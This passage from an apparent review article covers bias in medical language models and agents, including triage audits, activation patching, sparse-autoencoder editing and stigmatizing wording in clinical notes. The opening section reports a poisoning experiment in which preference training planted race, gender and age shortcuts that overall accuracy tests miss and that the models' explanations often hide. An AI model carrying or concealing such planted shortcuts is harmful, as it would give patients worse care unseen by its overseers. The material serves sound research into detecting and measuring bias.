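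Two thousand examples is very few compared with the billions of tokens in pretraining, and only about 750 of them taught the model a clinical mistake, because in half of the 1,500 trigger cases the biased answer was also right for the patient. Wang and colleagues did not try smaller sets, so fewer than 2,000 examples might also be enough. Their data were also unusually consistent. A real dataset in which doctors undertreat some Asian patients and treat others properly would give a weaker signal, and the experiment did not measure how many such examples a model would need.

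After preference training, the successful models kept most of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, about 99% with the race shortcut, 96% with the gender shortcut and 88% with the age shortcut. A hospital that tested only overall accuracy could easily miss the race or gender shortcut.

Reading a model's explanations would reveal some biases more often than others. Wang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and checked the cases in which the models chose the biased answer. In those cases, the reasoning openly relied on race 79% of the time for the race shortcut, on gender 44% of the time for the gender shortcut, and on age only 9% of the time for the age shortcut.

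All the training patients in this experiment were synthetic. A developer who chooses which synthetic patients a model learns from can therefore create a bias with a modest number of them. This makes the Agent Hospital proposal more credible in one respect, because it confirms that synthetic patients can change how a model treats a group. It also means that a flawed set of them could do real damage.

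### Finding sex and race inside the model

An LLM processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. If some of these numbers represent the patient's sex, changing them should change the model's answer as if the patient's sex had changed. Activation patching tests this directly:

1. Run the model on a simple sentence, such as "The patient is Male", and save the activations for "Male" at one layer.
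2. Run the model on a second text, such as a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. At the same layer, replace the activations of one token in the second text with the saved ones, let the model continue, and see what changes.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied the method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. They repeated it across layers and tokens and scored each attempt as

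(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the word "Male" before the change and p* the probability after it. A score of 1 means that the change made "Male" certain. If the probability rose from 2% to 51%, the score would be 0.5.

The model encoded a patient's sex mainly in the last part of the disease's name, at layer 18. It normally described 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients as women. When the researchers doubled the strength of the "Male" activations and inserted them at that location, the model described every patient as a man, and its descriptions stayed fluent. Activations from the word "prostate" had the same effect, so the model had evidently linked that word to being male. The encoding of race was more spread out, across early and middle layers, and changing a single layer had less effect than it did for sex.

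The researchers then checked whether these representations affect clinical judgments. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed sex, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Inserting "Black" instead of "White" raised it by about 8 points, though the increase varied considerably with the wording of the question. In a separate test, the model listed possible diagnoses for a patient, most likely first. Changing the patient's sex moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places, and changing race moved it by 0.08. Each of these comparisons used a single case, so they show that the representation can affect a diagnosis but not how often it does.

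Patching gives good evidence that a representation causes a biased decision, because researchers change only the representation, not the text. The problem with using it as a remedy is that it replaces one identity with another. Erasing the representation of sex would come closer to removing the bias, but an agent needs to know a patient's sex to consider an ectopic pregnancy.

Race should matter less often, so it is a better candidate for erasure. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) tried this in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to "Black" and "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

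Strengthening this feature raised the share of "yes" answers about whether a patient would turn belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by less than 10 points. The researchers had picked a strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text readable, so these figures exaggerate the effect on an ordinary patient, but the contrast between the groups is hard to dismiss. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

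Removing the feature worked well in an artificial task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, the share it described as Black fell from 88% to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace also tested more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. There, removing several race features at once shifted the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Three of the five racial gaps they measured did not change, and the other two shrank slightly. They suspect that race is mixed with clinical concepts in realistic notes, and that removing one would therefore damage the other. Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It narrowed four of the five gaps but overcorrected the fifth.

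Editing activations is therefore useful for finding a bias but is not yet a dependable way to remove one. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most hospitals that rent a commercial model don't have.

### Retrieved documents

An agent that searches medical literature may find different evidence for different patients. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added a race or gender to medical exam questions and compared the passages that a search returned for each version. The passages common to the versions made up about 61% to 76% of all the distinct passages returned. At that level of overlap, two searches that return 15 passages each would share roughly 11 to 13.

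A change in the search results is a bias only if it makes the answers worse for some patients, since adding almost any word to a search can change what it finds, and some passages about a particular group may be relevant. The study's evidence on this is weak. One model's accuracy differed by up to 13 percentage points between groups, but its average accuracy was 18.7% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, so these differences are little guide to how a working medical agent would perform.

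*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested a better-performing system, GPT-4o Mini, with and without retrieval on 300 pairs of questions that differed in gender and 300 pairs that differed in ethnicity. The model was right about 70% of the time without retrieval and slightly more often with it, and retrieval introduced no significant gap between groups. However, with samples of this size, the test could detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more. It also measured only whether exam answers were correct, not what care the model would recommend.

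Researchers have shown that a patient's identity changes what an agent retrieves, but not that this harms patients when the system is capable. An agent could plausibly retrieve an old guideline with a race-based formula and follow it. Retrieval could also help by supplying the current formula to a model that has memorised the old one.

### Stored cases and rules

Some agents keep notes from experience, as the doctors in Agent Hospital do with their case base and experience base. A single note can change a diagnosis. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents*, had GPT-3.5 play a doctor who interviews simulated patients, and the agent misdiagnosed a patient with double vision and weak arms. The researchers then added one rule to its instructions, drawn from the failed attempt: for a patient with these symptoms, order a particular antibody test instead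 of a brain and spine scan. On the next attempt, the agent ordered the test and correctly diagnosed myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly.

That experiment did not measure bias between patient groups, so the risk described here is an inference. Suppose an agent correctly suspects an infection in a patient whom no doctor tested. The record lists the patient as healthy, so the agent's suspicion counts as a mistake. The agent then writes a rule to avoid suspecting infection in similar patients, and applies it from then on. If doctors undertest one group, more of these mistaken rules will concern that group.

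Stored rules are easier to check than a model's parameters because people can read them. A developer who finds a rule that mentions a patient's race can ask for the evidence behind it or delete it. A rule that never mentions race but affects one racial group more than others would be harder to spot.

### Colleagues in a consultation

Developers sometimes have several agents discuss a case, hoping they will correct one another. Hassan, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one agent is openly prejudiced (*Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*). They told a doctor agent, for example, that it was uncomfortable with the patient and did not trust the patient's judgment. The agent could question the patient, order tests and consult a specialist agent before making a diagnosis.

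On one set of cases, a prompt about race cut diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 56%. On a harder set, a prompt about weight cut it from 52% to 28%, and the average number of tests per case fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The chance to consult a specialist did not prevent these losses. But each condition had 25 cases, so a drop of 24 percentage points represents only six patients. Prompts about ordinary reasoning errors, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, lowered accuracy just as much, which suggests that almost any instruction to reason badly has this effect. The experiment tested how a team copes with a prejudice written into its prompts, and a team may cope differently with one learned in training.

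In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied learned bias. They took 120 real emergency cases, changed the patients' demographic details, and gave the versions to teams of agents for triage. They tested models from five families with four ways of combining the agents' answers. In all 20 combinations, the team's decisions leaned the same way as its members' independent answers, rating Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical patients.

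Chance is an unlikely explanation. *Instability Floors* (2026) warns that a clinical agent's answers to an unchanged case can vary often enough to be mistaken for bias, but random variation would not push 20 combinations in the same direction. The direction is surprising because nurses at the US children's hospital described earlier were less likely to rate Black children as emergencies. The two results don't contradict each other, since the patients and hospitals differ, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent simply copies the inequality in medical records.

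Neither telling the agents to be fair nor hiding the patient's demographic details reduced the gap. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened it. The researchers attribute these results to bias already present in the agents' ordinary clinical numbers, which leaves nothing obvious for a late correction to remove.

The gap closed only when the agents could see different demographic versions of the same patient and combined them into one decision. Ji and colleagues tried a simpler form of this idea. They asked a model the same question about patients of different races and genders and took the most common answer, which reduced the largest gap in accuracy from 13 to 7 percentage points. But pooling can make advice worse when the characteristic is medically relevant. For example, advice pooled across both sexes could leave out a pregnancy test that a woman needs.

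## Do agents advise differently when only the patient's identity changes?

Many of the audited models change their advice when only the patient's identity changes. The effect is large for some questions, such as whether a patient needs a mental health assessment, and small for others, such as whether the case is urgent. A few audits found no difference, but a prominent one was too small to rule out a harmful gap.

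### How the audits work

These audits extend the counterfactual pair to many cases, each with many versions. Auditors usually add a phrase such as "Black woman" or "uninsured" to a case that otherwise identifies the patient only by age. They then compare the answers across versions of the same case, so differences between illnesses cannot distort the result.

Auditors can summarise the comparison as an average difference. If f(x, a) is the model's answer to case x with identity a, scored as a number, then over n cases

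D = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b)]

Auditors can also report the change rate, the share of cases in which the two answers differ at all. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that describing 100 patients as Black makes a model rate ten of them as more urgent and another ten as less urgent. Twenty patients got a different answer for no medical reason, so the change rate is 20%. But D is zero, because Black patients as a group are no worse off.

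Some changes in an agent's advice have nothing to do with the patient's identity. Auditors can measure a model's random variation by running each version of a case several times, or largely prevent it by making the model always choose its most probable answer. Even then, adding any phrase can change the advice in a borderline case, so the cleanest comparison is between two phrases of the same kind, such as "Black" and "White", rather than between a phrase and no phrase.

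### Nine models in the emergency department

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises an audit published in *Nature Medicine*. Researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the same study found a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients.

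*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, smaller round of the same project in more detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. The researchers made 24 versions of each case, 23 with a social description and one control without any. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. Each model answered four multiple-choice questions about every version, which gave 432,000 answers in total.

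For each question, the researchers calculated a bias score. They took the absolute difference between each group's average answer and the control's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the groups.

| Question | Lowest bias score | Highest bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient urgent? | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| How much testing? | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
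| Home, ward or intensive care? | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment? | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

The scores for the first three questions are so low that chance could explain much of them. Absolute differences cannot cancel out, so even a model with no bias scores above zero if its answers vary. If a model's yes-or-no answer flipped at random in 5% of 500 cases, the expected score would be about 0.8%. Omar and colleagues did not repeat their prompts, so they could not subtract this variation.

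Pooling results from the nine models gives better evidence of a small effect on urgency. Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients received 15 to 18 more "urgent" ratings per 1,000 patients than the control. Some groups received up to 322 more recommendations for mental health assessments per 1,000 patients, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by random variation.

For a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box, at least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment for the control patient but did recommend one if the patient was described as gay, bisexual, transgender or heterosexual. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from mentioning sexual orientation at all. A doctor might also wonder why a note about back pain included it. But the mention alone cannot explain the whole effect, because across all cases the models recommended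 assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

One case was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain that spread to the back, which can be a sign of a tear in the aorta. Most of the models added a mental health assessment if this patient was Black or homeless. Two physicians who reviewed the cases found no clinical reason for one. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so a doctor could defend offering some of them a screening, but this defence is much weaker for a patient with these symptoms.

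When the researchers questioned GPT-4o about 40 such recommendations, it cited the patient's identity in 30. It withdrew 20 of those 30, and four of the ten where it did not cite identity. A doctor could catch some of these errors by asking for reasons, but would have to suspect a problem first.

### Urgency ratings for real patients

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) used real emergency records instead of invented cases. They made 12 versions of each of 190 patients' records, combining two sexes with six racial groups, and asked seven models to rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

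GPT-4o-mini gave White men an average rating of 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38, a gap of 0.67 levels between patients with identical symptoms. It rated White women 0.29 levels more urgent than White men, but gave Black women and Black men the same average. Across all races, the gap between women and men was only 0.11 levels. Testing sex without race would therefore have missed most of the difference among White patients.

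White men ranked last in priority, or tied for last, in three of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini had no statistically significant differences by sex, race or the combination of the two. These results are more mixed than Lee and colleagues' claim that every model was biased and that all of them gave White men the lowest priority.

Where there was a racial gap, it often favoured groups that usually receive worse care. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, gave Black men an average of 2.71 and White men 3.10. Omar and colleagues also found a small increase in urgency for Black patients, and the teams of agents in *Disparity Laundering* showed a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for safety may have caused the preference, but they did not test this.

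Some older models showed the opposite bias. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models recommended better treatment for White patients than for Black patients with the same clinical information. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. Omar and colleagues also cite Zack and colleagues, who found racial and ethnic disparities in GPT-4's diagnostic recommendations.

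These experiments measured different things, so they don't establish that the bias reversed between model generations. But a developer has to measure the direction of a model's bias before trying to correct it. For example, training examples designed to make an agent treat Black patients as more urgent would widen the gap in GPT-4o-mini.

### One phrase at a time

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They added a single phrase to each case and compared the urgency ratings with and without it. They prompted the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details.

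The researchers first ran each model five times on unchanged cases. One small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, gave the same answer all five times in only 4% of cases, so they dropped it. Most of the others gave the same answer every time. But phrases about race or language changed 19% of the ratings from Qwen2.5-7B, 40% from a 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and 53% from GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

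These rates alone do not show that a model treats one group worse, because "White" was also one of the added phrases. We also need the direction of the changes, which the table gives for Qwen2.5-7B and for a copy that the researchers fine-tuned for triage.

| Added phrase | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Fine-tuned model: less urgent | Fine-tuned model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
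| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding "Black" changed slightly more of the original model's ratings than adding "White", but the increases and decreases in urgency nearly cancelled out in both groups. Of the 352 children, a net 6 were rated less urgent with "White" and a net 7 with "Black". The model reacts to almost any extra words, and the table gives little sign that it favours either race.

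Housing had a much clearer effect. Phrases about stable and unstable housing each changed about 18% of ratings, but in opposite directions. The model tended to rate a child with a stable home as less urgent and a homeless child as more urgent, which the change rates alone would not have shown.

Income affected urgency ratings in the same direction as housing, with children from richer areas rated as less urgent. In the audit by Omar and colleagues, richer patients got more tests. A single model could show both patterns, since urgency and testing are separate decisions. For example, an agent might put a poor patient ahead in the queue and then order fewer scans for them.

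### Questions with a right answer

For most of these cases, the auditors did not check which version of the advice was correct. Exam questions avoid this problem because they have known correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) took 150 questions from a collection of US medical licensing exams and put a short introduction before each, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". They used six introductions, covering White, Black and Hispanic men and women.

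The six models were GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, a version of DeepSeek R1, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Of their 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer to the question without an introduction. MedGemma was the most accurate (87.1%) and changed the fewest answers, but that was still 16.0% of them.

These figures probably overstate the effect of identity. The researchers added the introductions automatically, so some clashed with the question. A case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old, and one introduction was attached to a question about a research study's statistics. A model might change its answer because the text no longer makes sense. The overall rate also includes answers that changed when the patient was described as "White", so it doesn't measure whether any group got more wrong answers.

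### When an audit finds no difference

Some audits have found no difference. In an early study of GPT-4 by Ito and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, adding demographic information did not affect the model's triage performance. But the study had only 45 cases, too few to detect much besides a large effect.

A more recent null result concerns ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days of its release, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 scenarios and made two forms of each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added examination findings and test results. They then put each form through 16 combinations of four details:

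- the patient was Black or White
- the patient was a man or a woman
- a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, or had not
- the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance or transport, or did not

The researchers collected 960 answers and checked for undertriage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than the correct level. ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 17.0% of the relevant answers and White patients in 14.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer writes that the study found no statistically significant demographic bias.

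That is accurate, but the comparison used only 224 of the 960 answers, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. These came from the 14 case versions that had a single correct answer and in which the patient needed to see a doctor within 48 hours or make an emergency visit. The advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients.

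The gap of three answers comes entirely from one case, a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the case included test results, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the Black patient in four of eight answers and the White patient in one of eight. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. The result is a reason to test more cases like this one, but not good evidence of bias.

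The result isn't good evidence of fairness either. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that their data are compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points less undertriage of Black patients to about 14 points more. In a standard calculation that treats the answers as independent, a test with 112 answers per group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 15 points, which would mean that the service undertriaged Black patients twice as often. Detecting a three-point gap reliably would have taken about 2,300 answers per group.

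Those answers would also have to come from many more scenarios. A reviewer pointed out that the 960 prompts amounted to fewer than 960 separate tests, because most of the variations made no difference to the result. Testing the system on sixteen near-identical versions of one asthma attack shows little about how it handles other illnesses.

In their reply to an earlier round of reviews, Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that their result does not rule out clinically meaningful undertriage of Black patients. They attribute the wide range to "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". The data support this more cautious reading better than the paper's description of ChatGPT Health as resistant to the biases found in other models.

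The study is some evidence against a very strong racial bias, because it could detect another strong effect. In cases where two urgency levels were both acceptable, the share of answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In the same cases, the share was 7.1% for Black patients and 9.6% for White patients.

Undertriage was a much bigger problem for the system than unequal treatment. It underestimated the urgency of asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, regardless of who the patient was, but made no such errors on four classic emergencies such as stroke. According to Pulse, a British publication for doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model.

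### Newer, larger and more specialised models

Larger models have not been consistently less biased than smaller ones. In the audit by Omar and colleagues, the mental health bias score was 11.4% for the larger Gemma model and 2.2% for the smaller one, while the larger Llama model did slightly better than the smaller one. Medical training did not guarantee stable ratings either. In the children's cases, phrases about race or language changed 13% of the ratings from a small MedGemma model and 40% of those from a larger one.

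Reasoning before answering seems more promising. When Lee and colleagues asked four of the models they tested to think step by step, the gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women in GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.66 levels to 0.23. But three of the four models still had some significant difference by sex or race. The clean result for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, also suggests that reasoning helps, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well without such training.

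However, reasoning did little to improve accuracy. On a larger set of hospital records, o3-mini rated 43% of patients as less urgent than the nurses had. Some of the nurses' scores were surely wrong, but a model can give every group the same bad advice.

The biggest improvement in these audits came from training on the task itself. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 245 expert-written cases and about 117,000 LLM-written cases. Each LLM-written case was paired with a real nurse's urgency score. After fine-tuning, phrases about race or language changed 5% of the model's ratings, down from 19%. To check that the model had not learned to ignore all added text, the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, and the model raised the urgency every time.

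This result is encouraging for training agents on synthetic patients, because most of the training cases were synthetic. But the model was trained for accurate triage, and the experiment did not test whether changing the mix of patients would have helped. The model also learned from nurses' scores. If it learned from them to misjudge symptoms that are more common in one group, an audit that changes only the child's identity would miss that error.

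None of these audits includes the leading models of late 2026. The most recent audits include GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and several of the largest effects come from models released in 2024. The studies are therefore better evidence of what kinds of bias to look for than of how biased current models are.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they chose different comparisons. Omar and colleagues compared each group with a patient who had no stated identity, while Lee and colleagues compared groups with one another. In the ChatGPT Health study, the prompt stated the race of Black patients but not of White patients, so the test could not separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race at all. The back pain case and the word "White" in the children's cases suggest that merely mentioning an identity can have a large effect.

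Bias also depends on how much room the question leaves for judgment. Omar and colleagues found the largest differences in how often models suggested a mental health assessment, a decision with no fixed threshold. An obvious stroke leaves almost no room for judgment. The reassuring friend or relative in the ChatGPT Health study likewise had a significant effect only in the ambiguous cases. An audit built from clear emergencies will therefore tend to find less bias than one built from borderline complaints, even if both test the same model.

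Most of these audits also made the model choose from a short list. This makes answers easy to count, but it can hide differences. Two patients might both be told to "see a doctor within 48 hours", with only one warned about symptoms that should send them to hospital sooner. A forced choice can also exaggerate a difference, because a model that would have given a qualified answer has to choose one option. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of Chinese models, used a more open format, asking for ten ranked diagnoses, a list of serious illnesses that a doctor must not miss, and the next steps in testing and treatment. It ran every prompt 25 times, which makes it possible to separate bias from random variation.

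Nearly all of these studies state the patient's identity explicitly, which may make models look fairer than they are. Fine-tuning can train a model to respond carefully when a prompt contains the word "Black", but a real record may reveal race through a name, a neighbourhood or a way of speaking. Lee and colleagues cite research that found hidden bias in LLMs against speakers of African American English. Finding no bias with explicit labels is therefore only limited evidence that a model will be fair when it works from ordinary notes and conversations.

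### From single answers to complete agents

Most of these experiments tested one answer to one prompt. The ChatGPT Health study tested a finished product, but instructed it to choose an urgency level even if it would normally ask questions first. The study therefore could not show whether the product would have asked Black and White patients different questions.

Small effects of a patient's identity could add up when an agent works in steps. If identity has a 2% chance of changing each decision, independently, and the agent makes ten decisions about what to ask and which tests to order, the chance that at least one of them changes is about 18%. A later step might correct the change or build on it. Audits that check a single answer cannot show which happens, and Mount Sinai says the next stage of its research is to simulate conversations with several steps.

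*Disparity Laundering* provides the closest evidence so far on this question. It studied teams of agents and found that discussion did not remove the individual models' bias. But the teams received a complete case, so they did not have to gather the information themselves.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with nurses' urgency scores 57% of the time on its own and 68% of the time when it could consult 40 similar past patients. This method, which resembles the case base in Agent Hospital, was among their most accurate. They ran their bias audit only on models without such examples, so it can't show whether the improvement came partly from copying the nurses' bias.

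## Does the wording of the record sway an agent?

The audits described so far changed who the patient was and kept the rest of the note the same. In real records, the rest of the note differs too, because doctors write about some patients with more doubt or blame than about others. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such wording and labels change an agent's advice. Each found an effect, and the three that also varied the patient's stated race found that wording or labels had a larger effect than race.

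### The same findings in doubting language

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that laboratory tests and scans do not explain). For each note they prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements, of which seven expressed doubt, seven assigned blame and seven maligned the patient's character or circumstances. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

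In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "still has 10/10 pain", while in the stigmatizing note he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" The pain score is the same, but the second wording casts doubt on it.

The researchers wrote some versions of the note with 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 replacements of mixed kinds, and others with 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single kind. Including the neutral note, there were 15 versions for each condition. They combined every version with 128 sets of demographic details, so each model answered 1,920 prompts per condition. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5, which are newer than most of the models in the identity audits. For each prompt, the model chose one of four options, and the researchers scored the choice by how much care it offered.

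| Condition and problem | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
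| Fibromyalgia, pain at work | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for workplace adjustments | Both |

The effect of the wording is the difference between a model's average scores on the two kinds of note:

Δ = S(stigmatizing) − S(neutral)

A Δ of −15 could mean, for instance, that 30 of every 100 patients had dropped one step in the table.

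All nine models recommended less care after reading stigmatizing notes. One stigmatizing sentence was enough for a statistically significant change, and the reduction grew steadily as the number of sentences rose to seven. The one-sentence result is the most relevant to hospitals, since Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in only 2.5% of admission notes. Phrases expressing doubt lowered treatment scores the most. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their advice the most, and GLM-5 the least.

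Fibromyalgia patients lost the most care and sickle cell patients the least. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fibromyalgia has no objective marker. When every test is normal, the patient's account is most of the evidence, so a note that discredits it leaves a model with little other evidence to use. Standard treatment protocols for sickle cell pain may have limited the loss of care.

The researchers also had the models fill in a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions such as how much they respect the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. Scores fell for every model in every condition, most steeply for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues infer that the wording damages a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment advice does not worsen. This inference goes further than their evidence, because questionnaire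 answers are also output text and they did not examine the models' activations. The scores could still matter if a hospital used such a model to write to patients.

People react to wording in similar ways. *Words Matter*, which describes a training workshop for clinicians, recounts an experiment in which mental health professionals read about either a "substance abuser" or a "substance user". Those who read "abuser" were more likely to judge the person's character and to recommend punitive measures.

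The experiment with the nine models has two weaknesses. First, its score goes up with more care, whether or not more care is right, so a scan that finds nothing and changes nothing scores higher than sensible waiting. Second, some of the paired phrases differ in fact as well as tone. The neutral sickle cell patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while the stigmatized one "frequently overuses" it and runs out early. In the obesity notes, a knee examination "limited by discomfort" becomes one with "poor effort", which a doctor could reasonably take as a different finding. The effect of all 21 phrases therefore mixes tone with content. The sentence about the patient's pain score does not have this second problem.

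### Wording compared with identity

Because Huang and colleagues varied demographic details and wording in the same experiment, they could compare the two. For treatment choices they used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together:

V = √(χ² / (n × k))

Here n is the number of answers, k is one less than the number of categories in the smaller set, and χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the categories were unrelated. V is 0 when the choice of treatment is unrelated to the variable and 1 when the connection is complete. V was far larger for stigmatizing language than for name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation.

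Part of that difference arises because altering a dozen phrases changes a note much more than replacing "White" with "Black". Huang and colleagues also conclude that the main source of bias is shifting from demographics to wording, but they tested no older models, so they cannot show a shift.

Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, a study of referrals to joint specialists. They gave five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 cases, each phrased in three ways. They added controlled details about the patient's demographics, the clinical context or the way someone described the case, and compared the models' answers with physician-validated answers. Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and a language barrier had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected demographics to distort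 the answers most.

Describing the patient as anxious had a large effect. The models attributed symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers about patients described this way, compared with 4.5% at baseline. A dismissive remark by the referring doctor also made the models less accurate, mainly because they rated the case as less urgent. A lower urgency rating means the patient waits longer even though the findings have not changed, and in this specialty untreated inflammation can destroy a joint.

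### Patients who later got worse

Studies that use invented cases can't show whether a change in advice would have harmed anyone. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues addressed this with records of patients whose outcomes they knew. Their institution, UT Southwestern, describes the design in a statement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). The records came from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first.

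In each pair, only one patient had deteriorated. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked that patient at rates well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*).

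Describing the patient as a frequent emergency visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. These figures are the worst results among the combinations tested, and Alexander notes that the models varied a lot. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

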